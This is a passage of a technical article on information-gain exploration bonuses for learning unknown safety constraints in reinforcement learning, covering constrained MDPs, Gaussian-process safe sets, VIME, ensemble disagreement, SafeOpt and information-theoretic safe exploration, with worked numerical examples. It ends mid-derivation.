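# Information-gain exploration bonuses for learning unknown constraints in reinforcement learning

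## Unknown constraints and rewards for exploring

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Some tasks also limit the agent's behaviour. For example, a robot arm must not hit objects around it, and a drug dose must stay below a maximum. A limit is an unknown constraint if the agent cannot compute it in advance and has to infer it. An exploration bonus is an extra reward that the agent computes internally and adds to its total for visiting informative or unfamiliar states. An information-gain bonus equals the expected reduction in uncertainty about some unknown, which here is the constraint.

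### The constrained problem

The usual model of a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after an action (the dynamics), and a reward function r(s, a). A policy π assigns to every state a probability for each action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

J_r(π) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ],

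where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function c(s, a) and a limit d. Writing J_c(π) for the expected total cost, which has the same form as J_r with c in place of r, the problem becomes

maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) use this form in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* and point out that keeping the two functions apart prevents an agent from making up for harm by earning more reward. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) note in *DOPE* that the best policy under such a limit may have to randomize, which is never necessary in an ordinary Markov decision process. Suppose one route earns 10 at a cost of 1, another earns 4 at no cost, and the limit d is 0.5. An agent that must commit to one route can only take the second and earn 4. An agent that flips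 a coin between them has an expected cost of 0.5 and earns 7 on average.

Half of those runs still incur twice the cost limit. An expected-cost constraint allows this, which makes it unsuitable for some tasks. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only over a stable surface. One mistake breaks the glass, and good behaviour on other runs does not make up for it. Such tasks need a limit at every step, c(s_t, a_t) ≤ w. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists minimum distances and maximum doses as further examples. It describes these limits as significantly harder to handle than limits on total cost, because the policy must stay inside the safe region under every random outcome.

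Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven intermediate forms of constraint, including a cap on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. That probability is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps, so capping the expected number at 0.01 also caps the probability at 0.01. The converse fails because a policy that enters the unsafe region in one run out of 200 and then stays there for 100 steps has a probability of 0.005 but an expected count of 0.5. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise states that, with a suitable cost function, the cumulative constraint implies the probabilistic one but is not equivalent to it. When d = 0 and costs are never negative, the expected-cost constraint bans every costly action.

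### What may be unknown, and what counts as evidence

Three parts of this problem can be missing, and the cost function is the most obvious. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates a missing cost function with an agent that can cross either of two bridges to reach a goal. The agent earns more the faster it arrives, and the lower bridge is quicker. A lion occupies that bridge in the real world but not in the simulator where the agent trains. Nothing in the task reward, which the paper calls the nominal reward, favours the upper bridge.

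The threshold can be unknown even when the agent can measure the relevant quantity accurately. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe cars merging on a highway. The gap between cars is easy to measure, but the gap that counts as safe is smaller in slow, dense traffic and larger in bad weather. A list of allowed and forbidden policies cannot determine both the scale of the costs and the threshold, since doubling both leaves the list unchanged. Anwar and colleagues therefore take the threshold as given and recover only the cost function.

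Finally, the agent may not know the dynamics. For example, it may know that falling into water is costly but have no model of how far it slides on wet ground. Wendl and colleagues study this case. Bura and colleagues leave both the dynamics and the costs unknown and give the agent only the cost limit. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) study a rover on a map that can predict exactly where each move leads but does not know which places are safe. The term "unknown constraint" covers all of these cases, and information about one unknown part may be useless for learning another.

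Evidence about an unknown constraint comes in four kinds. The most informative is a measured safety value. In the island navigation task from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a robot that is not waterproof has to cross an island, and at each step it reads its distance to the nearest water. A reading that falls from 3 to 2 to 1 is a warning before the robot enters the water. Without that reading, the robot gets only a signal on violation, a yes or no that turns to yes once the robot has entered the water and broken, which ends the episode.

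Expert demonstrations give the agent evidence without requiring it to act, but they are harder to interpret. The fact that an expert never crossed the lower bridge proves little by itself, because experts also avoid places that are merely useless. The lion case is informative because the expert gave up reward by taking a longer route. The fourth kind of evidence is human labels, where a person marks behaviour as acceptable or not, ranks alternatives, or steps in to stop the agent. Liu, Xu and colleagues observe that interventions can be used even for systems that people cannot operate well enough to give demonstrations. Wachi and colleagues mention Safe RLHF, which uses human feedback to keep a language model's output harmless while preserving its helpfulness.

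### Why the task reward does not pay for evidence

An agent that only maximizes its task reward may never gather evidence about the constraints. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, report that deep reinforcement learning mostly fails even at the task itself when rewards are sparse. Learning to gather evidence about a constraint is harder still, since doing so may earn no task reward at all. In the island task, each step subtracts 1 from the score and reaching the goal adds 50. If the agent already has a working path, a four-step detour to inspect an unfamiliar shore lowers that episode's score by 4, even if it would reveal a shorter safe path for every later episode.

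Random actions would gather some evidence by accident, but, as Leike and colleagues point out, they do not guarantee safety. The alternative is to pay for the evidence:

total reward = r(s, a) + η × bonus(s, a).

The bonus weight η converts information into units of task reward, and setting it is a separate problem. If the detour yields 2 bits, it is worthwhile for any η above 2. According to Aubret and colleagues, a weighted sum of this sort is the main way to combine the task reward and the bonus. The task reward is a fixed function of what happens in the environment, but the bonus depends on what the agent has already seen, and a good one shrinks as a place becomes familiar.

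The policy that maximizes an exploration bonus does not always gain the most knowledge. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, judge a policy by how well its record of experience can substitute for experience under other policies. They construct one simple environment in which policies can maximize any of four bonuses, each in a specified form, and still fall short by this criterion: visit counts, prediction error, empowerment (a measure of how much actions influence later states) and information gain. The example shows that such failures are possible, not how often they occur, and the paper also gives conditions under which such bonuses do work.

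### Putting numbers on uncertainty

Entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution is. For a quantity X with possible values x it is

H(X) = −Σ_x p(x) log p(x),

in bits if the logarithm has base 2 and in nats if it is the natural logarithm. A bridge with an even chance of being forbidden carries 1 bit of uncertainty. At 90 to 10 the figure is 0.47 bits, and at certainty it is zero.

A Bayesian posterior is the belief that results from combining a prior belief with data D. For an unknown θ, Bayes' rule gives

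p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D).

In the lion example, suppose the lower bridge is equally likely to be forbidden or allowed, and an expert would take the long way with probability 0.95 if it is forbidden and 0.2 if it is not. After one demonstration of the long way, the probability that the bridge is forbidden rises to 0.475 / 0.575, or about 0.83, and the entropy falls from 1 bit to about 0.67. Information gain is the average reduction in entropy over all possible observations, computed before any observation is made.

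Most constraints concern more than one bridge. For an unknown function, such as the safety value at every point of a map, the standard tool is a Gaussian process, which treats the function's values at any finite set of points as jointly normal. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, explains the central ingredient, the kernel k(x, x′), which sets the covariance between the values at two points and usually makes nearby points more strongly correlated. With a prior mean of zero and n measurements y_n that carry noise of variance v, the posterior mean and variance at x are

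μ_n(x) = k_n(x)ᵀ (K_n + vI)⁻¹ y_n

σ_n²(x) = k(x, x) − k_n(x)ᵀ (K_n + vI)⁻¹ k_n(x),

where k_n(x) holds the covariances between x and the measured points, K_n those among the measured points, and I is the identity matrix. Take a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.25 and a single reading of 2. At the measured point the mean becomes 1.6 and the variance 0.2. At a point whose correlation with it is 0.5, the mean is 0.8 and the variance 0.8. An uncorrelated point keeps its prior.

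In a Gaussian process model, the measured value affects the posterior mean but not the posterior variance. With a fixed kernel, the agent can therefore calculate how much a measurement would reduce its uncertainty before taking it, which makes that reduction convenient to use as an exploration bonus. However, the calculation relies on the safety value varying smoothly. Turchetta and colleagues remark that if the safety value can jump without warning, no method can ensure that every visited state is safe.

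The two variances in these formulas measure different kinds of uncertainty. The posterior variance σ_n² is epistemic, meaning that more data would remove it. Ten readings at the same spot reduce it from 1 to about 0.02. The noise variance v is aleatoric. It comes from randomness in the world, so the eleventh reading is as noisy as the first. A bonus for raw prediction error mixes the two and can keep an agent watching random static forever (the "noisy-TV" problem). A bonus for information gain about the underlying function avoids this in principle. However, *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) notes that estimating information gain requires a posterior over the environment, typically a Gaussian process or a Bayesian neural network, and that these take a lot of computation and scale poorly to camera images and robotics. Many methods therefore reward a stand-in, such as the variance of a learned model.

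### Optimism and pessimism

A mean and a standard deviation give a range of plausible values, μ_n ± β_n σ_n, where the confidence width β_n is the number of standard deviations. Some papers write this width as √β_n instead. An agent can act on either end of the range. Suppose an action has an estimated constraint value of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the limit at each step is 1, and β_n is 2. The optimistic estimate is 0, so an agent using it would try the action, which may well be within the limit. An agent using the pessimistic estimate, 1.2, would avoid the action. If nearby measurements reduce the standard deviation to 0.1 without changing the mean, the pessimistic estimate falls to 0.8, and the second agent can take the action too.

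Algorithms usually handle unknown rewards with optimism. In *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009) choose the point with the largest μ + βσ, where μ is the predicted mean and σ is the standard deviation. They found that choosing the highest mean tends to get stuck in a local optimum, while choosing the highest variance wastes samples where the function cannot be large. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020) applies this kind of upper bound to the task reward, interprets the second term as an exploration bonus, and keeps a separate belief about safety.

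Bura and colleagues show that if an agent is also optimistic about the constraint, its policy can respect the limit in the most favourable plausible model but break it in the real one. They therefore add a penalty to the estimated cost of rarely tried actions, but this discourages the agent from trying the actions it needs to learn about. When they implemented OptPessLP, an earlier algorithm that uses such a penalty, it was so conservative that it fell back on its initial safe policy for long stretches. Their algorithm, DOPE, encourages exploration with an optimistic model of the dynamics and a reward bonus for under-explored actions, and it clearly outperformed its predecessors in their simulations. DOPE doesn't compute an entropy to set this bonus, but uses a lack of visits as a proxy for how much the agent could learn about the dynamics and costs.

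Constraint learning needs pessimism to decide where the agent may go now, and optimism to choose which of those places might yield reward or expand the area it can explore. In Wendl and colleagues' method, the agent explores boldly inside a learned simulation, but on the real system a cautious policy takes over whenever the pessimistic cost estimate reaches the limit. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an optimistic lower bound for cost as well while exploring, to correct excessive caution. However, the true cost can exceed the limit even when the lower bound is under it.

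### Obeying at the end, or throughout

Whether that matters depends on when the constraint has to hold. Zhao and colleagues separate methods that require only the final policy to be safe from methods that require every intermediate policy π_1, π_2, …, π_n to be safe too. Methods in the first group can search freely and learn from their mistakes, while those in the second must be more conservative. A safe final policy is usually enough for a simulated robot, but not for a physical robot or a patient.

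To satisfy an unknown constraint throughout learning, an agent also needs some initial knowledge, because otherwise it cannot certify that its first action is safe. Turchetta and colleagues therefore supply a set of states known to be safe, and Bura and colleagues supply a baseline policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit. Earlier algorithms let the total violation over K episodes grow like √K, so a hundred times more episodes bring ten times more violation. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows that if the agent knows a strictly safe policy, the total violation can be zero with arbitrarily high probability, while the reward lost to learning still grows only like √K. If such a policy exists but the agent does not know it, the total violation stays bounded as K grows. These guarantees apply to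 the expected cost of each policy, so a single episode can still exceed the limit.

An agent that must never violate a constraint cannot plan to learn from violations. Its exploration bonus must instead reward information it can collect without violating the constraint. This information can come from measurements near the constraint boundary, demonstrations, answers from people, or a model of the dynamics accurate enough to predict costs the agent has not yet incurred.

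## Measuring what an observation reveals about a constraint

To pay an agent for learning about a constraint, one needs a number for how much an observation y would reveal about it. Let C stand for the unknown constraint and h for the history, which is everything the agent has done and seen so far. The information gain about C is

I(y; C | h) = H(C | h) − E_y[ H(C | h, y) ].

The first term is the agent's present uncertainty about C, and the second is what it expects to remain after the observation. Bayes' rule gives an equivalent form,

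I(y; C | h) = H(y | h) − E_C[ H(y | C, h) ],

which starts from the unpredictability of y and subtracts whatever unpredictability would remain if the agent already knew C. This version is often easier to compute, because it needs only predictions of the observation and no updated belief. It also explains why pure static earns nothing. Knowing the constraint would not make static any more predictable, so the two terms cancel.

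### A shortcut that may be forbidden

Suppose a robot's route contains a shortcut cell that is forbidden with probability p, and entering the cell reveals whether it is forbidden. No uncertainty remains afterwards, so the information gain equals the entropy before entry, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.469 bits at p = 0.1 and 0.081 bits at p = 0.01.

Now suppose the robot gets only a label that is right 80% of the time. Even if the robot knew the cell's status, it would still have 0.722 bits of uncertainty about the label. At p = 0.5 the gain is therefore 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. A second, independent label would add 0.182 bits, but the total gain from any number of labels cannot exceed the robot's initial uncertainty of 1 bit.

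| Probability that the cell is forbidden | Gain from a reliable label (bits) | Gain from an 80% label (bits) | Expected violations per bit, reliable label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.105 | 1.92 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.278 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.469 | 0.105 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.012 | 0.12 |

With a reliable label, the bonus is highest where the probability p of a violation is 0.5. A robot that followed the bonus alone would head for the cells it was least sure about and violate the constraint in about half of them. The bonus is also symmetric, so a cell that is probably forbidden (p = 0.9) gets the same bonus as one that is probably allowed (p = 0.1), although entering it is nine times as likely to be a violation. The formula doesn't penalize violations, so a separate penalty is needed. The peak at p = 0.5 is dangerous because the robot must enter a cell to get its label. It would be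 harmless if a camera or a person could supply the same label from a distance.

Asymmetric label errors shift the peak in information gain away from p = 0.5, where p is the probability of a violation. For example, if a sensor misses half of all violations but never raises a false alarm, the gain is largest at p = 0.4, where it is 0.322 bits.

These figures are averages, and a single result can leave the robot less certain than before. At p = 0.1, an 80% label that reads "forbidden" raises the probability to 0.31 and the entropy from 0.47 to 0.89 bits. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, notes the same feature of mutual information, which is the general name for this quantity: the contribution of one pair of events can be negative, but the average never is. An agent whose bonus was the actual fall in entropy after each step would lose reward for receiving a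 surprising warning. The usual remedy is to pay the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old belief to the new one,

D(new ‖ old) = Σ_C p_new(C) log₂( p_new(C) / p_old(C) ),

which is never negative and has the same average. The "forbidden" label then earns 0.24 bits and an "allowed" label 0.06.

### The same formula with a different unknown

VIME (Variational Information Maximizing Exploration; Houthooft et al., 2016) uses a divergence of this kind as its exploration bonus. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) describes it as the first method to do so. A Bayesian neural network represents a belief about the parameters θ of the dynamics. Each transition updates that belief, and the bonus is the divergence between the updated belief and the previous one. VIME therefore rewards information about the environment's dynamics.

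A bonus for information about the dynamics θ can leave an agent ignorant of what is forbidden. Suppose the robot can cross ten patches of ice, each equally likely to push it left or right, or enter the shortcut cell, whose dynamics it already knows. Crossing the ice yields 10 bits about the dynamics and none about the constraint C, while entering the shortcut yields 1 bit about C and none about the dynamics. With this bonus, the robot will cross the ice, and even after it has mapped every patch, it will get no bonus for entering the shortcut. If the robot's beliefs about C and θ are independent, and its observations depend only on θ, then it gains no information about C however much data it collects.

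Information about the dynamics and information about the constraint overlap when the dynamics determine the constraint. Suppose the robot knows that water is forbidden but not how far it slides on wet ground. The distance is fixed and equally likely to be one, two, three or four cells, and the water is four cells away. A test slide on the same surface, far from the water, provides 2 bits of information about the dynamics. It also shows whether the risky move would end in the water, which provides 0.811 bits about the constraint. In such cases, the gain about the constraint can never exceed the gain about the dynamics, and it may be far smaller.

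Even an observation that is informative about the cost function may not help identify forbidden cells. For example, a cell's safety value might have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean five standard deviations inside the limit. Measuring it with a noise variance of 0.25 yields 1.16 bits about the value but almost none about whether the cell is forbidden, because the uncertainty about that was already below 0.00001 bits. The measurement may still be worth taking if it gives information about the safety of a different cell that the agent has not visited.

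### Ensemble disagreement and model variance

VIME's bonus has two practical drawbacks. It requires a new posterior after every transition, and the agent can compute it only once the transition has happened, which is too late for planning. Caron and colleagues therefore use the expected gain, written in terms of predictions:

EIG(s, a) = H[ p(s′ | s, a) ] − E_θ( H[ p(s′ | s, a, θ) ] ),

where s′ is the next state. To estimate it, they train several neural networks separately on the same data and treat each as one plausible model of the dynamics. The first term becomes the entropy of the networks' averaged prediction and the second the average of their individual entropies. The difference, known as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the networks disagree. If one network gives a 90% chance of sliding left and another gives 10%, the averaged prediction is an even bet and the disagreement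 is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. If both say 50%, the slide is just as unpredictable but the disagreement is zero, because the networks agree that it is random.

Another stand-in uses only variances. In *MAXINFORL* (Sukhija, Coros and colleagues, 2024) the bonus is

Σ_j log( 1 + σ_j²(s, a) / σ² ),

where σ_j² is the model's epistemic variance for output j and σ² is the variance of the noise. The outputs are the components of the next state together with the task reward. The paper describes this sum as an upper bound on the information gain that is exact when the posterior is Gaussian. The Gaussian entropies in Caron and colleagues' derivation carry a factor of ½, so for independent Gaussian outputs the true gain is half the sum. The factor doesn't affect which action earns the largest bonus, and a different bonus weight η cancels it.

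With one output, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, a first reading gives ½ log₂ 5 = 1.16 bits. A second reading at the same place gives 0.42 bits, and an eleventh gives 0.07. A bonus equal to the variance would rank actions in the same order as information gain if the noise were the same everywhere, but the rankings can differ if the noise varies. For example, a variance of 2 with a noise variance of 4 gives only 0.29 bits, even though the variance is twice that of the first reading.

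If the cost were added to the predicted outputs, the sum would include information about the constraint, but the other terms could easily outweigh it. In the Ant Maze tasks that Caron and colleagues use, the state has 27 positional features. With the task reward and a cost added, the cost would be one of 29 terms. An agent could collect most of the available bonus by learning how its legs move. For the constraint to have much effect on the bonus, the designer has to reward the cost term separately.

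### Attraction to noise

Prediction error, the distance between the predicted next state and the actual one, is a simpler signal. Predictive entropy is only the first term of the expected information gain. Both are prone to the noisy-TV problem.

Caron and colleagues compared these signals in a version of Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They made the car's movement noisier at high speed and near the valley floor. As the car acted at random and the networks learned from its transitions, the disagreement bonus fell towards zero, but prediction error and predictive entropy levelled off at higher values. When the noise was constant, disagreement followed nearly the same course, but predictive entropy was consistently lower.

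With bonuses calculated along imagined trajectories 100 steps long, the agent that used expected information gain solved the unevenly noisy task within 1,000 steps in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 8 for the agent that used predictive entropy. With constant noise, the counts were 17 and 10. Planning mattered as much as the choice of bonus. In the constant-noise version, agents that received the same bonuses only after acting, without planning, scored no better than random agents.

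Visit counts avoid some of this attraction, because a bonus of 1/√N falls with the number of visits N whatever the outcomes look like. But a count doesn't measure how much the robot learned from each visit. After one visit with a reliable label, the robot has nothing more to learn from the shortcut cell, yet the bonus for a second visit is still 71% of the first. With an unreliable label, the bonus falls by the same amount even though the robot is still unsure. Caron and colleagues also point out that a count treats each state and action as a separate case, so it does not reflect structure that would let an agent predict one patch of ice from another.

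### The alarm environment

Viteri and colleagues analysed these bonuses in a simple environment: a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with it. If it inspects, it learns immediately whether the alarm will ever ring, and the machine's display then stays blank. If it plays, it learns nothing at startup, but the display keeps producing digits and colours in response to button presses. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, so the digits and colours give it no new information. The agent can hear the alarm in either mode.

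There is no cost or limit here, but whether the alarm will ever ring can stand in for whether the shortcut is forbidden. An agent that inspected could reproduce everything a playing agent would have seen, by simulating the display and copying the alarm signals, but a playing agent cannot reproduce the inspection answer. If a policy inspects with probability s, the best reconstruction of that answer has a worst-case error of (1 − s)/2. This is zero for a policy that always inspects and one half, no better than a coin flip, for one that never does.

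Three kinds of bonus lead the agent to the display:

- **Visit counts.** The bonus falls as an observation becomes familiar, and the active display keeps supplying variety. Over any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximizes the total skips inspection.
- **Surprise.** The agent earns −log₂ of the probability it had assigned to what it saw. After playing, each display step pays 1 bit on average for a random colour that the agent knew would be random. After inspecting, it pays nothing. Every maximizing policy skips inspection, for every discount factor between 0 and 1.
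- **Empowerment.** This is the mutual information between the agent's actions and what it later observes. In Belikov's example, an agent in an open grid cell with four moves to four different neighbours can have 2 bits of it. In the alarm environment the buttons control the displayed digit, which is worth 1 bit at each display step, so only policies that never inspect are optimal under discounting or a long-run average.

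Empowerment is a true mutual information, but it measures control, which an agent can have over a display it fully understands.

Every policy that maximizes information gain about the alarm inspects, as it should, over any finite horizon and for any discount factor below 1. The agent starts with probability 1/2 that the alarm never rings, and each possible delay is half as likely as the delay one step shorter. With a discount factor of 0.9, inspecting is worth about 1.68 bits and playing about 1.27, because playing yields the information later.

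Without discounting, the preference disappears, because the prior contains 2 bits of uncertainty and every policy eventually resolves all of it. A playing agent only has to listen for the alarm. After ten silent checks, it assigns a probability of 1/1025 to the alarm ringing later, and its average uncertainty keeps shrinking towards zero. However, if the alarm is due at the twentieth check, the agent is wrong at the tenth while being almost certain that the alarm will never ring. However long it waits, the alarm could still ring later. An average gives little weight to rare cases like this one, which is also why a cell with a 1% chance of being forbidden offers so little bonus, however serious the violation would be.

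Discounting helps in the alarm environment because the better evidence also comes sooner. When the better evidence comes later, discounting can lead the agent to choose the worse evidence. Suppose an agent must choose permanently between learning one bit now and waiting ten steps to learn both that bit and a second one. At a discount factor of 0.9, the two later bits are worth 0.70 and the immediate bit is worth 1, so the agent chooses the single bit.

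Viteri and colleagues prove that undiscounted information gain ranks every strict improvement in evidence higher if there are finitely many possible worlds and the prior gives each a nonzero probability. The second condition means that the average error limits the error in each world. If every world has probability at least a, an average error of ε allows an error of at most ε/a in any one of them. For example, if the least likely candidate constraint has probability 0.001, an average error of 0.0001 still allows an error of 0.1 for that constraint. The theorem guarantees the right ranking of policies, but possibly none of them can identify the constraint.

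The same result holds for the undiscounted Brier reward, which is the sum of squared changes in the agent's probabilities, but not for every measure of how much beliefs change. In a second example, four bits are unknown, for instance whether each of four cells is forbidden. One action reveals all four at once. Another reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. The information-gain reward is 4 bits for the first action and 3 bits for the second. If the reward is instead the sum of absolute changes in probability, the totals are 1.875 and 3, so an agent maximizing it chooses the second action and never learns whether the fourth cell is forbidden.

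Viteri and colleagues construct a different score for infinitely many worlds. The score is 1 minus a weighted sum of errors, each measuring how badly the agent's history reproduces one of a list of experiments the agent could have run. It rises with every strict improvement, whatever the set of worlds, but no general algorithm can compute it, so it is not a practical bonus. They also tested finite versions on 22 sets of four or eight worlds. Minimizing the average reproduction error gave better evidence than the Brier reward in 18 sets and worse evidence in 2. This is weak support, because they designed the comparison after looking at the cases, and an earlier benchmark had shown no wins over the Brier reward.

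### Fixed constraints and passing states

An agent can keep earning an information bonus forever if the quantity it measures information about keeps changing. Suppose a machine rolls a die under a cup at every step, and the agent can lift the cup. Each look reveals log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, about the current roll, so an agent rewarded for that information can keep lifting the cup without learning anything of lasting use. If the bonus is for information about the die's bias, which is fixed, it shrinks over time, because the first rolls are informative and the thousandth adds very little.

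For a fixed constraint, the gains from successive observations add up to the gain from all of them together:

Σ_t I(y_t; C | h_{t−1}) = I(y_1, …, y_n; C) ≤ H(C).

The total expected gain cannot exceed the initial uncertainty, so the shortcut cell can yield at most 1 bit in total, however often the robot returns to it.

The choice of C therefore matters when the limit depends on circumstances. For cars merging on a highway, the safe gap grows in bad weather. If C is today's safe gap, each change in the weather creates new uncertainty, and so a new bonus. If C is the rule that links weather to the safe gap, the agent receives the bonus for learning the rule, and receives little in a familiar kind of rain.

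The total information that readings can provide about a continuous unknown has no upper limit, because specifying a real number exactly would take infinitely many bits. The gain from each further reading still shrinks quickly. In the Gaussian example with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the total is 2.68 bits after 10 readings, 4.32 after 100 and 5.98 after 1,000.

### When the bonus fades

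If an exploration bonus never faded, the agent would keep giving up task reward to collect it. Information gain fades because further observations don't change the agent's belief once it has settled on the truth. Caron and colleagues prove that information gain about the dynamics converges to zero in probability as data accumulate, and that a policy's value under the combined reward then converges to its value under the task reward alone.

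The proof assumes that the next state equals an unknown function of the current state and action plus Gaussian noise of constant variance. It also assumes that the prior gives some probability to models arbitrarily close to the true one, and that the data can distinguish the true model from models far from it, with error probabilities that fall exponentially in the number of observations n.

The speed depends on how hard the function is to learn. With a Gaussian process prior and a suitable kernel, the bonus shrinks at the rate

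n^( −1 / (2 + D/α) ),

where D is the number of input dimensions and α measures how smooth the function is. For D = 2 and α = 2 the rate is n^(−1/3), and halving the bonus takes 8 times as much data. For D = 8 it takes 64 times as much. The rate applies to data that the agent collects passively, without choosing where to look, and Caron and colleagues note that active choice can improve it under some conditions.

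These assumptions can fail in constraint learning. A robot that avoids the shortcut cell collects no data about it, so the cell's potential gain stays at 1 bit no matter how many steps the robot takes elsewhere. Meanwhile, the bonus for learning the dynamics may shrink to zero, but this indicates only that the robot has learned how it moves.

A low bonus can also reflect false confidence. If the prior gives the shortcut no chance of being forbidden, the expected information gain is zero from the start, and the robot never receives a bonus for checking. Ensembles carry a milder form of this risk, because separately trained networks may happen to make similar predictions about places where none of them has data. Caron and colleagues report that ensembles' uncertainty estimates rarely cover the true values as well as those of Gaussian processes, although planning with an ensemble did only marginally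 worse than planning with a Gaussian process in a 50-state chain where the agent had to find a distant reward. That agent could visit every state, whereas an agent barred from part of the map can reduce its uncertainty about that part only through evidence gathered elsewhere.

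## Learning the limit from measurements inside the safe set

An agent can learn about a place it may not enter if nearby places have similar safety values. Suppose it can measure a safety value f(x) and may enter a point x only when f(x) ≥ 0. If f is smooth, a high reading at one point is evidence that nearby points are safe too, so the agent can work outwards from a point it knows to be safe.

In the simplest version, the agent can pick any point in its safe set without having to travel there. It gets a noisy reading of f at that point, then picks again. A point might be a drug dose or the settings of a robot's controller. With a controller, each reading takes a whole trial run.

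### Building the safe set

Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, model f as a Gaussian process and define the safe set after n readings as

S_n = { x : μ_n(x) − β_n σ_n(x) ≥ 0 } ∪ { x_0 }.

A point is in the safe set if even its pessimistic estimate satisfies the constraint. The known safe start x_0 is included by assumption because, with a prior mean of zero, every pessimistic estimate is negative before the first measurement, so no point would otherwise qualify.

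Suppose the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.25, the confidence width is 2 and the first reading at x_0 is 2. A neighbour whose correlation with x_0 is 0.9 then has a mean of 1.44 and a standard deviation of 0.59. Its pessimistic estimate is 0.25, so it joins the safe set. At a correlation of 0.8, the pessimistic estimate is −0.12, so the point stays out. The cut-off is about 0.83.

Ten readings at x_0 with the same average would lower the cut-off to 0.72. More readings there could never bring it below 0.71, because even exact knowledge of f(x_0) leaves weakly correlated points uncertain. To expand the safe set further, the agent has to measure at the points it has just certified. The safe set therefore grows in steps, and it can stop growing before it includes every safe point. If a wide forbidden strip separates two safe regions, an agent that starts in one may never certify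 the other.

### SafeOpt and the most uncertain point

The agent still needs a rule for choosing which safe point to measure. The best-known older rule comes from SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui, Gotovos and colleagues presented in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). SafeOpt looks for the point with the highest f while measuring only points where f stays above a threshold. Sui and colleagues tested it on film recommendation and on spinal cord stimulation for injured patients.

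SafeOpt certifies new points with a Lipschitz constant L, which is a limit on how steeply f can change:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′),

where d is distance. If the pessimistic estimate at x is 0.6 above the threshold and L is 2, every point within 0.3 of x must be safe. If L is 6, the radius shrinks to 0.1.

SafeOpt then identifies two groups of safe points. Expanders are points where an optimistic measurement would certify at least one new point as safe, so they tend to lie near the boundary. Potential maximizers are points that could still have the highest value. The algorithm measures the point in either group with the widest confidence interval.

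It therefore rewards uncertainty about f at the measured point, not how much the reading would reveal about the safety of other points. Only the restriction to expanders steers the search towards the boundary, and that restriction depends on L. *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Schreiter et al., 2015) uses an entropy criterion for f, which Bottero and colleagues describe as equivalent to measuring the most uncertain point anywhere in the safe set.

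The right value of L is rarely known. The original SafeOpt can certify forbidden points as safe if L is set too low, and its safe set can stop growing if L is set too high. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018), which introduces a two-stage variant called StageOpt, notes that an accurate estimate may be hard to compute in real applications.

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) removes the Lipschitz constant L. The method certifies a point as safe if the Gaussian process's lower confidence bound there is above the safety threshold. A safe point counts as an expander if measuring a value equal to its upper confidence bound would raise a new point's lower bound above the threshold. The most uncertain safe points usually lie on the boundary of the safe set.

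Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, show that the agent can also learn the limit without an exploration bonus. Their algorithm samples at random from a set of known safe points for a fixed number of rounds before it starts pursuing reward. The reward lost can grow in proportion to the length of this first phase, which has to last until the safe set is likely to contain the best action.

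### Information about the safety of another point

Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration (ISE), by Bottero and colleagues, rewards a measurement at x for the information it provides about whether another point z is safe. It has no task reward, so information gain is the whole objective.

The unknown is an indicator Ψ(z), equal to 1 if f(z) ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. Let r = μ_n(z)/σ_n(z), the number of standard deviations between the estimate at z and the limit. The probability that z is forbidden is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −r. The entropy H[Ψ(z)] is 0.693 nats, or 1 bit, when the estimate is at the limit, 0.437 nats when it is one standard deviation away, 0.109 at two and 0.010 at three.

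The information gain, I({x, y}; Ψ(z)), is the average fall in this entropy after a reading y at x. The average over y has no closed form. Bottero and colleagues noticed that the entropy, plotted against r, looks like a bell curve. They replaced it with a true bell curve that has the same height and curvature at r = 0:

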